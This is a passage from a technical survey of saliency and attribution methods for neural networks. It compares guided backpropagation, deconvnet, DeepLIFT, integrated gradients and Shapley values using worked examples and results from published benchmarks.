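The first player has the turn at an input if play crossed an even number of negative weights to reach it, and the opponent has the turn if the number was odd. The game also multiplies each route by factors that restore the sizes of the weights, such as 10 in the example above. The plain gradient at an input then equals the first player's total there minus the opponent's.

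The path from x₃ has two negative weights, so its overall sign is positive. The backward gate still stops it after the first of those weights, because the signal is negative there. The path from b in ReLU(a − b) has one negative weight, so its overall sign is negative, but it is kept because no gate lies below that weight. Whether the gate removes a path therefore depends on where its negative weights are, not only on how many there are.

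The gate also acts on the total signal at a unit, which may combine many paths. In the formula for guided backpropagation, each ReLU on a path has an extra factor of 1[s > 0], where s is the sum of everything that has reached that unit from above. A second hidden layer is enough to show the consequences. Let x = 1 and

- h = ReLU(x) = 1
- u₁ = ReLU(2h) = 2
- u₂ = ReLU(4 − 3h) = 1

All three ReLUs are on, so the deconvnet and guided backpropagation agree. The table gives the score of x for three different outputs:

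| Output | Total of positive paths | Total of negative paths | Plain gradient | Deconvnet and guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ + u₂ | 2 | 3 | −1 | 0 |
| 2u₁ + u₂ | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| u₁ − u₂ | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2 |

For u₁ + u₂, h receives signals of 2 and −3. Their sum is −1, so the gate blocks both, and the positive path's contribution is lost along with the negative one's. Doubling the weight of u₁ changes the sum to 4 − 3 = 1, which passes. The negative path's contribution is now included in the sum, and the score is correct.

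For u₁ − u₂, all the evidence favours a higher output, because x also raises the output by lowering u₂. The gate blocks the signal of −1 at u₂ before the weight of −3 below can turn it into +3, so the score is 2 instead of 5.

The scores are therefore no longer linear in the output weights. Sundararajan and colleagues list linearity among the properties an attribution method should have, meaning that the scores for a weighted sum of two networks should be the same weighted sum of their separate scores. Guided backpropagation gives x a score of 2 when the output is u₁ alone and 0 when it is u₂ alone. For u₁ + u₂ the score should then be 2, but it is 0, so linearity can fail even when both output weights are positive.

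DeepLIFT's basic rule fits the path formula of Ancona and colleagues, with multipliers in place of slopes. A unit's multiplier does not depend on the weights above it, but the backward gate in deconvolutional networks and guided backpropagation does, so changing one output weight can switch other paths on or off.

### Explaining the opposite output

Whatever raises y lowers −y by the same amount, so an explanation of −y should be the explanation of y with every sign reversed. This matters when y is the difference between two logits, such as "cat" minus "dog", since −y is then "dog" minus "cat". For the four-input network, the scores are:

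| Method | Scores for y | Scores for −y |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | (2, −3, 1, 0) | (−2, 3, −1, 0) |
| Deconvnet | (2, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 3, −1, 0) |
| Guided backpropagation | (2, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 3, −1, 0) |

Only the plain gradient reverses its signs when y is negated. The guided backpropagation map of −y contains x₂ and x₃, which were missing from the map of y, and leaves out x₁.

The original deconvnet can produce the map of −y instead of the map of y without warning. It starts the backward pass from the value of the chosen activation. This is harmless for a unit with a ReLU, whose value cannot be negative, but a logit can be negative. Starting from y = −1.5 gives (0, 4.5, −1.5, 0), which is 1.5 times the map of −y. Starting from 1, as in the calculations above, avoids this.

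Subtracting the guided map of −y from the guided map of y gives the plain gradient, (2, −3, 1, 0). This works for any network with a single hidden layer of ReLUs, because each signal is positive for either y or −y and so passes the backward gate in one of the two runs.

With more layers, the second run, on −f, may not help. In the example by Sundararajan and colleagues, with x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, guided backpropagation gives (1, 0) for f. For −f, the signal is already negative at the outer ReLU and is blocked there, so the map is (0, 0) and the influence of x₂ appears in neither map.

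## Networks with random weights: the clipped signal redraws the image

Weili Nie, Yang Zhang and Ankit Patel proved in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018) that guided backpropagation can produce a recognisable copy of its input from an untrained network. They wanted to explain why, on a trained classifier, guided backpropagation and the deconvnet give clearer pictures than the plain gradient does, yet almost the same picture whichever class the user selects. They trace both effects largely to the backward gate, which removes the negative signals that would otherwise cancel the positive ones.

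### The proof

Nie and colleagues start with a three-layer network consisting of the image, a convolutional layer with N filters and a ReLU, and a fully connected layer that produces the logits. Every weight is an independent sample from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation c. Because the weights are random, a picture of what this network has learned would be noise.

Each filter, with weights w, covers one small image patch y at a time. The hidden unit for that patch connects to the chosen logit with weight v. The unit fires, meaning that its ReLU is on, if the angle between w and y is less than 90 degrees. In the backward pass, each unit adds v·w to the map at the position of its patch. The forward gate leaves out units that did not fire, and the backward gate leaves out units with a negative v.

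With many filters, the sum over all of them is close to N times the average term. The output weights and the filters are independent, so this average is the product of two simpler ones:

| Method | Average output weight | Average filter | Result at each patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0 | 0.4c in the direction of the patch | Noise |
| Deconvnet | 0.4c | 0 | Noise |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.4c | 0.4c in the direction of the patch | A multiple of the patch |

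The random output weights average to zero, but their positive parts average to c/√(2π), or about 0.4c. The filters behave in a similar way. Taken together, they point in all directions and cancel out. Those that fired on a patch all lean towards it, so their sideways parts cancel and the part along the patch remains. (The averages in the table count blocked weights and filters as zeros.)

A two-pixel patch shows the cancelling exactly. Let the patch be (1, 0) and the filters (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Each filter occurs twice, once with an output weight of +1 and once with −1. The first two filters fire.

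- The plain gradient adds and subtracts each of these two filters, which gives (0, 0).
- The deconvnet adds all four filters once, which also gives (0, 0).
- Guided backpropagation adds the two that fired, which gives (2, 0), twice the patch.

For the patch (0, 1), guided backpropagation gives (0, 2). The logit is 0 in both cases because the evidence for and against it balances. The guided map shows only the evidence for it, which has the same shape as the input. Reversing the sign of every output weight reverses the meaning of the logit but leaves the guided map unchanged.

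In a real random network the cancelling is not exact, but the leftover noise grows only with the square root of N, while the copy of the patch grows with N. Putting all the patches back in their places gives the first theorem, that guided backpropagation with enough filters approximately returns the input image for any class. The class enters the calculation only through the output weights, whose positive parts have the same average for every class. By the second theorem, the plain gradient and the deconvnet both return approximately Gaussian noise.

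The last step of the first proof treats all patches as equally strong and ignores the borders of the image. Patches in a real photograph vary in strength, and the formula divides each one by its own strength, so the copy should have more even contrast than the original.

### Why the deconvnet needs max-pooling

The deconvnet has no forward gate, so its map includes the filters that did not fire, and these cancel the ones that did. A max-pooling layer can act as the gate. A ReLU outputs zero for a unit that did not fire, so the largest value in a pooling window belongs to a unit that fired, if any did. If the four units in a two-by-two window each fired independently with probability one half, at least one would fire in 15 cases out of 16. The deconvnet sends its signal back to the position of the maximum, so the map includes mostly filters that fired, and they again average to something like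 the patch.

Nie and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that pooling selects a unit exactly when it fired. The assumption fails when every unit in a window is off, or when a unit that fired loses to a stronger neighbour. Adding filters does not remove these errors, so the deconvnet's copy of the image stays imperfect. The researchers suggest this might explain the texture-like patterns in its pictures.

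Their experiments were consistent with this. They gave a 224 × 224 pixel photograph of a tabby cat to a three-layer network with random weights and 256 filters. Only guided backpropagation produced a recognisable cat. After they added max-pooling, the deconvnet did too, while the plain gradient still gave noise. This fits the earlier finding by Springenberg and colleagues that the deconvnet fails on networks without pooling.

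### Small filters make the copy sharp

By the paper's estimate, which leaves out some other factors, the number of filters needed for a good copy is proportional to p/ε², where p is the number of weights in each filter and ε is the permitted error. A filter covering three by three pixels in three colours has 27 weights, and on the order of a thousand such filters bring the error below 0.1.

In a fully connected network, each hidden unit has a weight for every colour channel of every pixel, or 150,528 weights for the cat photograph. With 4,096 hidden units, guided backpropagation returned noise. Nie and colleagues then shrank the photograph to 64 by 64 pixels and increased the number of hidden units to 70,000. The result was still worse than with a convolutional network of 64 filters.

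The size of the filters cannot be the whole reason. The fully connected network has 70,000 units with 12,288 weights each, or nearly six units per weight, whereas the 64 filters have 147 weights each, or less than one filter per weight. Overlap between patches probably explains the rest. The filters cover seven by seven pixels and move two pixels at a time, so most pixels lie in 9 to 16 patches, whose errors partly cancel. A fully connected network treats the whole image as one patch, so it has no overlapping patches whose errors could cancel.

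### From random weights to trained ones

Adding layers changes little as long as the weights are random. In a deep random network, the signal reaching the first convolutional layer is approximately Gaussian with mean zero, so the same averages apply. In a version of VGG16 with random weights, guided backpropagation and the deconvnet both reproduced the photograph in fine detail.

Training breaks the assumptions of the theorem, because trained weights are no longer independent random numbers. For trained networks, Nie and colleagues offer an approximation in two steps:

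1. Trained filters respond to particular patterns. Those in the first layer mostly detect edges, so patches without edges tend to drop out, and higher layers remove more. What remains is a partial copy of the image.
2. All the units in the first fully connected layer produce nearly the same partial copy. The backward gate gives each copy a weight of zero or more, and a weighted average of nearly identical pictures is the same picture again, whatever the class.

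Without the gate, some of the weights would be negative, so the common part of the copies could cancel. That would leave the differences between the copies, which would have to contain any information about the class.

The second step is the weakest part of the argument. It relies on the observation that, in trained VGG16, the weights leading into each unit of that layer have very similar distributions. The paper shows these distributions for two randomly chosen units out of 4,096. But even if two units have the same distribution of weights, the large and small weights can fall on different features, so similar distributions do not guarantee similar pictures.

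An experiment with partly trained networks supports the step better. Nie and colleagues loaded the trained weights of VGG16 up to a certain layer and left the later layers random. As they added trained convolutional layers, the guided map lost more and more of the background. Once all the convolutional layers had trained weights, loading trained weights into the fully connected layers, which turn features into a decision about the class, made almost no difference.

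They also randomised one layer at a time and left the others trained:

| Random layer | Guided backpropagation map |
|---|---|
| First convolutional layer | Blurry |
| A middle convolutional layer | Clean, but with much of the background |
| A late convolutional layer | Clean, without the background |

The map therefore depends on training, chiefly in the early layers, and is not just the output of an edge detector. Nie and colleagues compared it with a simple filter that subtracts the left-hand neighbour from each pixel. The two looked much alike, but guided backpropagation also removed some of the background. A related finding is that the maps look much the same after a trained network's weights are randomised, which Sarpong and Commey regard as one of the strongest empirical critiques of the method.

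ResNet-50, a deeper image classifier, has no hidden fully connected layer, so the second step does not apply to it as written. Its maps still behaved much like those for VGG16, apart from some additional grid-like textures. The effect may therefore occur in more networks than Nie and colleagues' explanation covers.

### Changing the class

In trained VGG16, guided backpropagation and the deconvnet each gave almost the same picture of the cat whether they started from the highest logit or a randomly chosen one. To check this on more images, Nie and colleagues took 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and picked two classes at random for each. For each method, they measured the pixel-by-pixel distance between the maps for the two classes. The average distance was much larger for the plain gradient than for the other two methods, in both the trained and the random network.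 In the trained network, it was slightly larger for the deconvnet than for guided backpropagation.

A large distance shows that a map changes with the class, but not that the change makes sense. Two maps of unrelated noise are also far apart, and the plain gradient produces only noise in the random network. Mahendran and Vedaldi had found that even the plain gradient's pictures changed little when the backward pass started from a different unit. The result is therefore stronger evidence against the clipped methods than for the plain gradient.

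Another test changed the image instead of the logit. It slightly altered a photograph of a panda with a standard attack that moves each pixel in the direction that most increases the network's error. The network then classified the panda as a "busby", a tall fur hat. The plain gradient map changed considerably, while the guided and deconvnet maps stayed almost the same. A map that explains the decision should change when the decision does, so these two maps behaved more like copies of the image, which had hardly changed.

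### RectGrad's attempt to restore class sensitivity

Kim, Koo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, proposed a stricter gate that they say avoids the problem. Their method, Rectified Gradient or RectGrad, passes the backward signal s through a ReLU only if the product of s and the ReLU's output a exceeds a threshold. The threshold is a percentile of these products within the layer. They used the 98th percentile in their main comparisons, so only about 2% of the units passed a signal. At the inputs, RectGrad multiplies the signal by the input and removes negative scores.

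With a threshold of zero, this method is guided backpropagation followed by the same last step. Kim and colleagues found that setting the threshold at any percentile between about 20 and 80 also gives similar maps, because most ReLUs are off and the threshold is close to zero. Above the 80th percentile, the maps become sparser. For a photograph of a butterfly, moderate percentiles highlighted the insect and nearby flowers, and percentiles above 95 highlighted the spots on its wings.

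RectGrad is designed to discard evidence against the prediction. Kim and colleagues explain why with the formula a₁ + 10a₂ − 100a₃ + 1000a₄ (plus a constant) and inputs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. The contributions are 3, 20, −100 and 0. A rule based on absolute size would select a₃, but they prefer one that selects a₂, because a classifier chooses the class with the highest logit and a₃ only lowers it. This is reasonable for finding what supports the chosen class, but it hides a₃, the term that matters most to the total of −77 (before the constant).

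Kim and colleagues give two reasons why the theorem about random networks does not cover RectGrad. The product a·s does not follow a Gaussian distribution, and the threshold varies from layer to layer. Both are true, but they do not show that RectGrad is sensitive to the class. To test this directly, Kim and colleagues ran a version of the panda test on another classifier, Inception V4. RectGrad's maps changed clearly for many altered images, and where they did not, the other methods' maps changed little either. From looking at the maps, they conclude that RectGrad is at least as class-sensitive as the alternatives. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and Navab (2020) later measured class sensitivity in *Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods* and found RectGrad about as insensitive as guided backpropagation.

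RectGrad has better numerical evidence for a different ability, finding pixels that a classifier can learn from. Kim and colleagues replaced the pixels that each method ranked highest with a constant value, trained new networks on the altered images, and measured how much accuracy remained. They then did the same with the lowest-ranked pixels and measured how much accuracy was lost. Lower scores are better in both columns:

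| Method | Highest-ranked pixels removed | Lowest-ranked pixels removed |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.556 | 0.444 |
| Plain gradient | 0.557 | 0.446 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.550 | 0.427 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.552 | 0.393 |
| RectGrad | 0.539 | 0.338 |

Guided backpropagation did slightly better than the plain gradient, which was no better than chance. But the researchers had cut off the low scores in the other methods' maps to make them as sparse as RectGrad's, so negative scores could not improve a method's result.

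*Input Bias in Rectified Gradients and Modified Saliency Maps* (2020) points out that RectGrad's last step, multiplying by the input, suppresses pixels whose value is near zero, however important they are. It proposes leaving the multiplication out.

### A test with known relevant objects

The best evidence for guided backpropagation comes from CLEVR-XAI, a test by Arras and colleagues in which a network answers questions about objects in computer-generated scenes. It has 10,000 images with 3 to 10 objects each, and 39,761 questions about a single object. The network answered 98.2% of these questions correctly.

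The table gives the average share of each map that fell on the relevant object, on a relevant object of more than 1,000 pixels, and on any object. The last column gives the share of the N highest-scoring pixels that lie on the relevant object, where N is the number of pixels in that object.

| Method | On relevant object | On large relevant object | On any object | Top pixels on relevant object |
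|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.53 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| Plain gradient | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| Deconvnet | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

Guided backpropagation beat the plain gradient on most of these measures, although the plain gradient put more of its map on large objects. The winning version of LRP distributes relevance in every hidden layer in proportion to positive contributions only, while a version that kept negative contributions in every layer did very poorly. Discarding negative evidence therefore seems to have helped in finding the relevant object. A backward gate is not enough by itself, however, since the deconvnet has one and came last among these five.

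These scores seem to conflict with the idea that guided backpropagation only redraws the image. A plain copy would show all the objects, yet about four-fifths of the attribution that fell on objects fell on the right one. The map can single out an object because the question in CLEVR-XAI is an input to the network, so a new question changes which ReLUs are on and, through the forward gates, changes the map. In an ordinary classifier, one forward pass produces the logits for every class, so the forward gates are the same whichever class the user picks.

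Arras and colleagues similarly argue that an image classifier detects all the important features whatever the class and combines them only at the end, so it is not surprising that its maps for different classes look alike. They think the demand for class-sensitive maps is slightly overstated for such networks. They also distrust tests that randomise a network's layers, because these tests examine a different network from the one in use.

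Their own test, though, could not have detected a failure of class sensitivity, because they only explained the answer the network had given. If that answer was "metal", the evidence for "metal" and the evidence against "rubber" lie on the same object, and the test counts them alike because it makes every score positive. A method could therefore get a perfect score and still give identical maps for both answers.

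The scores are also best cases, because the researchers chose the settings and the way of combining colour channels that gave each method its highest accuracy on these questions. With a black reference image instead of the best-performing one, the share of the integrated gradients map on the relevant object fell from 0.71 to 0.27.

### Ground-truth tests from 2025 and 2026

Newer tests suggest that such rankings depend heavily on the task. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP as Explanation*, reused the CLEVR-XAI images but changed the network to ResNet-18 and the question to whether most of the objects are metal or rubber. Integrated gradients put 15% of its map on the objects, about the same as a random map, compared with 97% in the original test. Katakam used a black reference, which may account for part of the drop.

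LRP lost its lead on brain scans. In *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025) used about 45,000 scans and trained networks to predict measurements such as the volume of one brain region. They processed the measurements so that only that region carried the information, and confirmed this by removing the region from the images, which left the networks almost unable to predict anything. LRP often highlighted unrelated regions, while SmoothGrad, which averages the plain gradient over noisy copies of the input, was consistently accurate. On ordinary photographs, LRP did better than SmoothGrad with the same software. A good score on rendered spheres and cubes is therefore weak support for using a method on medical images.

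Some methods without a backward gate also tend to redraw the image. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs and added a translucent watermark to some of the photographs. In one training set the watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it was a useful clue. In another it appeared on half of each, so it was useless. Networks trained on the first set performed much worse on images where the watermark no longer helped, which shows that they had used it.

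The attribution maps barely showed this. Clark and colleagues measured how strongly each map highlighted the watermarked area and compared two possible causes:

| Method | Variation explained by whether the test image had a watermark | Variation explained by whether the watermark was a useful clue in training |
|---|---|---|
| Deconvnet | 61% | 2% |
| Integrated gradients | 70% | 2% |
| LRP (version that keeps negative contributions) | 70% | 3% |

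The maps resembled the output of an edge filter that has no access to the network. When the researchers reversed the numerical coding of brightness, so that high numbers meant dark pixels, the deconvnet still highlighted the watermark, as an edge filter would. Integrated gradients mostly gave the watermark area less weight. This suggests that the deconvnet follows edges, while integrated gradients partly follows the pixel values it multiplies by.

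Clark and colleagues took the absolute value of every score, so we can't tell from their results whether the signed methods treated the watermark as evidence for "dog" and against "cat". *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) uses a measure that accounts for sign, called dual-polarity precision, which scores how well both the supporting evidence and the counter-evidence in a map match regions that experts have marked.

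## DeepLIFT on two small networks: saturation and the minimum of two inputs

Two networks, each with two inputs, show how DeepLIFT computes its signed scores. They also show that the most widely available version of DeepLIFT can still give an important input a score of zero.

### Differences, multipliers and the chain rule

DeepLIFT runs the network on both the reference and the actual input, so every unit has two activations. If unit t has the reference activation t⁰, its difference from reference is Δt = t − t⁰. Shrikumar and colleagues build on this with three definitions:

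- **Summation to delta.** Let C(x, t) be the contribution of Δx to Δt. The contributions of all the inputs to t must add up to Δt. This is completeness, applied to hidden units as well as to the output.
- **Multiplier.** m(x, t) = C(x, t) / Δx. It resembles a derivative, but covers the whole step from the reference to the actual value.
- **Chain rule for multipliers.** If x reaches z through hidden units y₁, y₂ and so on, then m(x, z) = m(x, y₁) · m(y₁, z) + m(x, y₂) · m(y₂, z) + …

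Under the chain rule, if the inputs' contributions to each hidden unit add up to that unit's difference, and the hidden units' contributions to z add up to Δz, then the inputs' contributions to z also add up to Δz.

The backward pass therefore works like ordinary backpropagation, with multipliers in place of derivatives. At the inputs, it multiplies each multiplier by the input's Δx to get that input's contribution.

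*Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) had already given the same definitions in different notation. It used one multiplier for both positive and negative contributions, and the 2017 paper added a rule that separates them.

### The Linear and Rescale rules

The Linear rule covers fully connected and convolutional layers. If y = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, then Δy = w₁Δx₁ + w₂Δx₂ + …, so each input's multiplier is its weight. The bias b cancels because it is the same in both forward passes, so DeepLIFT never gives a score to a bias.

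The Rescale rule covers functions of a single input, such as a ReLU. Summation to delta leaves only one possible multiplier, Δy / Δx. When Δx is close to zero, the method uses the derivative instead, to avoid dividing by a tiny number.

At a ReLU, the multiplier depends on whether the unit was on in each pass. Here z⁰ and z are the pre-activations for the reference and the actual input:

| Reference | Actual input | Multiplier | Example |
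|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | 1 | z goes from 1 to 3: 2/2 = 1 |
| Off | Off | 0 | z goes from −3 to −1: 0/2 = 0 |
| Off | On | z / (z − z⁰) | z goes from −1 to 3: 3/4 |
| On | Off | z⁰ / (z⁰ − z) | z goes from 1 to −1: −1/−2 = 1/2 |

The multiplier stays between 0 and 1 because a ReLU's output never changes in the opposite direction to its input or by a larger amount. The multiplier depends only on the two forward passes, so it scales backward signals of −3 and +3 by the same factor.

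The fractions also prevent sudden jumps in the scores. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example y = ReLU(x − 10) with a reference of 0. At x = 9.99 the output is 0, and at x = 10.01 it is 0.01. Gradient × input jumps from 0 to 10.01, while the Rescale score rises from 0 to only 0.01. If the unit fed an output through a weight of −1, gradient × input would give x a score of −10.01 as evidence against the output, although the output had fallen by only 0.01.

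### A saturated network

The first network is y = 1 − h, where h = ReLU(1 − i₁ − i₂). The table shows both forward passes:

| | Reference | Actual input | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| i₁ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| i₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| z = 1 − i₁ − i₂ | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| h = ReLU(z) | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| y = 1 − h | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The multipliers are −1 from h to y, −1/−2 = ½ across the ReLU, and −1 from each input to z, so their product is ½. Each input has changed by 1, so each scores ½, and the scores add up to 1, which equals Δy.

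The plain gradient is (0, 0), because the ReLU is off for the actual input. Guided backpropagation also gives (0, 0), because both of its gates block the signal of −1. Rescale halves the signal to −0.5, and the weight of −1 below the ReLU then turns it into 0.5.

Setting one input to zero at a time worked for the four-input network but fails here. The output is still 1 at (0, 1) and at (1, 0), so neither input seems to have an effect, although together they raised the output from 0 to 1.

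Evidence against a prediction can saturate too, as in the earlier example ReLU(1 − x). If the output here were h itself, Rescale would give each input −0.5, while the gradient would still be zero. In a similar example from the 2016 paper, two inputs move from 0 to −1, which turns off a ReLU and lowers the output from 0.5 to 0.1. DeepLIFT divides the change of −0.4 between them in the ratio 1 to 2, or about −0.13 and −0.27.

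The same paper nevertheless shows only positive DeepLIFT scores in its comparison of methods on photographs, so the pictures omit the evidence against each class that DeepLIFT retains.

### The minimum of two inputs

The second network computes the smaller of two numbers:

- h₁ = i₁ − i₂
- h₂ = ReLU(h₁)
- o = i₁ − h₂

If i₁ is larger, h₂ equals i₁ − i₂, and subtracting it from i₁ leaves i₂. If i₁ is smaller, the ReLU outputs 0 and o = i₁. For the input (3, 2), h₁ and h₂ are both 1 and the output is 2. With a reference of (0, 0), every reference activation is 0.

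The plain gradient is (0, 1). The first input reaches the output directly with a weight of 1 and through the ReLU with a weight of −1, and these cancel. The second input reaches the output only through the ReLU, with a weight of −1 × −1 = 1. The gradient correctly describes small changes, since raising i₁ above 3 does not change the output and raising i₂ slightly increases it.

Guided backpropagation gives (1, 0), the reverse. The signal at the ReLU is −1, so the backward gate blocks it. That removes the only path from i₂ and the path that cancelled i₁'s direct effect. All the attribution therefore goes to i₁, which has no local effect, and none to i₂, which currently sets the output.

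Guided backpropagation would give (1, 0) for any input, because the signal at this ReLU is always −1. If we write the minimum as i₂ − ReLU(i₂ − i₁) instead, it always gives (0, 1), which happens to match the gradient at (3, 2).

Rescale gives (0, 2). By the Linear rule, i₁ contributes 3 to h₁ and i₂ contributes −2. The ReLU's multiplier is 1, so these contributions carry over to h₂ unchanged. Subtracting them from the direct contributions gives 3 − 3 = 0 for i₁ and 0 − (−2) = 2 for i₂.

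These scores add up correctly, but they don't show that the output depends on both inputs. Setting either input to 0 would lower the minimum from 2 to 0. Shrikumar and colleagues trace the problem to i₂'s contribution of −2 to h₂. If i₁ were 0, i₂ could not lower h₂, because the ReLU would already output zero. The −2 therefore depends on i₁ as well, but Rescale assigns all of it to i₂.

### The RevealCancel rule

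RevealCancel treats positive and negative contributions to a nonlinear unit separately. Let Δx⁺ be the total of the positive contributions to the unit's input and Δx⁻ the total of the negative ones. For a unit y = f(x), the rule measures the effect of each total twice, once without the other total and once with it, and takes the average:

- Δy⁺ = ½ [f(x⁰ + Δx⁺) − f(x⁰)] + ½ [f(x⁰ + Δx⁻ + Δx⁺) − f(x⁰ + Δx⁻)]
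- Δy⁻ = ½ [f(x⁰ + Δx⁻) − f(x⁰)] + ½ [f(x⁰ + Δx⁺ + Δx⁻) − f(x⁰ + Δx⁺)]

The two multipliers are Δy⁺ / Δx⁺ and Δy⁻ / Δx⁻.

In the minimum network, the totals at the ReLU are +3 from i₁ and −2 from i₂:

1. Adding +3 first raises h₂ from 0 to 3. Adding it after the −2 raises h₂ from 0 to 1. The average is Δh₂⁺ = 2.
2. Adding −2 first leaves h₂ at 0. Adding it after the +3 lowers h₂ from 3 to 1. The average is Δh₂⁻ = −1.
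3. The multipliers are 2/3 for the positive part and −1/−2 = 1/2 for the negative part.
4. At the output, i₁ scores 3 − 2 = 1 and i₂ scores 0 − (−1) = 1.

The scores are (1, 1), so each input gets half of the minimum. For the saturated network, RevealCancel gives (0.5, 0.5), the same as Rescale, because both contributions to the ReLU are negative and there is no positive contribution to cancel them.

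RevealCancel separates signs by whether an input raised or lowered the ReLU's own input in the forward pass, and it keeps both. A backward gate separates them by whether the unit raises or lowers the final output, then deletes one of the two cases.

The Linear rule keeps the two totals separate across several layers by adding each term wᵢΔxᵢ to the next unit's positive or negative total, according to the term's sign. If a hidden unit's difference is exactly zero because its positive and negative parts cancel, the rule sends half the weight to each total so that neither part disappears.

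### The link to Shapley values

The averaging in RevealCancel comes from Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. Here the players are input features, which are switched one at a time from their reference values to their actual values. A feature's Shapley value is the change in output caused by its switch, averaged over all possible orders.

For the minimum at (3, 2), switching either input first changes nothing, and switching the other then adds 2. Each input's average contribution is therefore 1, as under RevealCancel. In the saturated network, the first input switched adds 1 and the second adds 0, so each gets 0.5.

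The general formula for feature i among d features, as Sarpong and Commey give it, is

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! × [v(S with i) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all sets S of other features and v(S) is the output when only the features in S have their actual values. The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i in a random order. An exact calculation needs 2ᵈ outputs, and the survey considers this generally infeasible for more than about 20 features.

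Shrikumar and colleagues describe DeepLIFT as a fast approximation. RevealCancel applies the idea to only two players at each nonlinear unit, the positive and the negative total, and shares each result in proportion within its group. With more than two inputs, this can differ from the true Shapley values. Take y = ReLU(a + b − c) with a = 1, b = 3, c = 2 and a reference of zero:

| Method | a | b | c | Total |
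|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescale | 1 | 3 | −2 | 2 |
| RevealCancel | 0.75 | 2.25 | −1 | 2 |
| Shapley values | 0.83 | 2.33 | −1.17 | 2 |

All three methods count c as evidence against a high output, but Rescale gives it the largest negative score. RevealCancel and Shapley values give it a smaller one because c cannot lower a ReLU output that is already zero.

Sarpong and Commey claim that DeepSHAP, which uses Rescale to approximate Shapley values, is exact for linear and ReLU layers with one fixed reference. The table shows a counterexample, a network consisting of one linear layer followed by one ReLU.

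### When integrated gradients and Rescale agree

For a function F, an input x and a reference x′, Sundararajan and colleagues define the integrated gradients score of feature i as

(xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

The integral is the average gradient on the straight line from the reference (α = 0) to the input (α = 1). Software estimates it by computing the gradient at points along this line, typically 20 to 300 according to Sarpong and Commey. The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′) by the fundamental theorem of calculus, apart from estimation error.

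Along the integrated gradients path for the saturated network, the ReLU is on for the first half, where the gradient is (1, 1), and off for the second half, where the gradient is (0, 0). The average gradient is therefore (0.5, 0.5). In the minimum network, the path is (3α, 2α), so i₂ is always the smaller input. The gradient stays at (0, 1), and the scores are (0, 2). Both results match those of DeepLIFT's Rescale rule.

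Rescale and integrated gradients must give the same attributions in these networks because no path from input to output passes through more than one ReLU. Along the straight line from the baseline to the input, the ReLU's pre-activation changes at a constant rate, so its average slope is Δy / Δx, which is the Rescale multiplier. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) proves a similar equivalence for a single layer and describes Rescale as layer-wise integrated gradients. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) also has a theorem stating this equivalence.

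Deeper networks can break the match. The function from the earlier example by Sundararajan and colleagues can be written in two ways:

- f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))
- g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The networks f and g give the same output for every input. With a reference of (0, 0) and the input (3, 1), the output rises from 0 to 1, and integrated gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both. Rescale gives the same scores for f. For g, the multiplier is 2/3 at ReLU(x₁ − 1) and 1 at the other two ReLUs, so the scores are (3 × 2/3, −1), or (2, −1). Rescale therefore assigns twice as much evidence against a high output in g as in f.

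This happens because the hidden units follow a bent path even when the input moves in a straight line. ReLU(x₁ − 1) stays at zero for the first third of the input's path and then rises, and the outer ReLU turns on only at the halfway point. Rescale uses only the start and end values of the hidden units, as if they had also moved in a straight line. The outer ReLU would have been on throughout that line.

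Sarpong and Commey state conditions under which the two methods coincide. The network may contain only linear layers and monotone functions such as ReLU, sigmoid and tanh, with no skip connections, attention or concatenation, and there must be a single fixed reference. Even then, the methods coincide only in the limit of small differences between input and reference. Network g meets the structural conditions, but the input (3, 1) is too far from the reference (0, 0) for the limit to apply. The minimum network has a skip connection and the methods still agree, so the conditions are not necessary for agreement.

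Rescale gives different scores for f and g, so it is not implementation-invariant, although one table in the survey also lists it as invariant. Elsewhere, the survey notes that a method based on discrete gradients can be complete without being implementation-invariant. RevealCancel gives (1.5, −0.5) for both versions, but one example does not show that it always would.

On real networks, the difference is often small. Ancona and colleagues found a very high correlation between Rescale and integrated gradients on most of their tasks, especially with simple models. They recommend against using Rescale on networks that multiply activations together, such as LSTM recurrent networks.

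Their example is ReLU(x₁ − 1) · ReLU(x₂). At (3, 2), with a reference of zero, the output is 2 × 2 = 4. Their formulation uses the ordinary derivative for the product, which gives each input a score of 4, for a total of 8. Integrated gradients gives 8/3 and 4/3, which add up to 4. The 2016 paper had a rule for products that gives each factor half of their joint effect. It would give 2 and 2, which also add up to the correct total.

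### How the reference changes the question

DeepLIFT's scores depend on the reference, as the contributions in the linear example did. In the saturated network, changing the reference from (0, 0) to (1, 0) changes both scores from 0.5 to 0. The output is already 1 at the new reference, so there is no change in output to attribute to the inputs.

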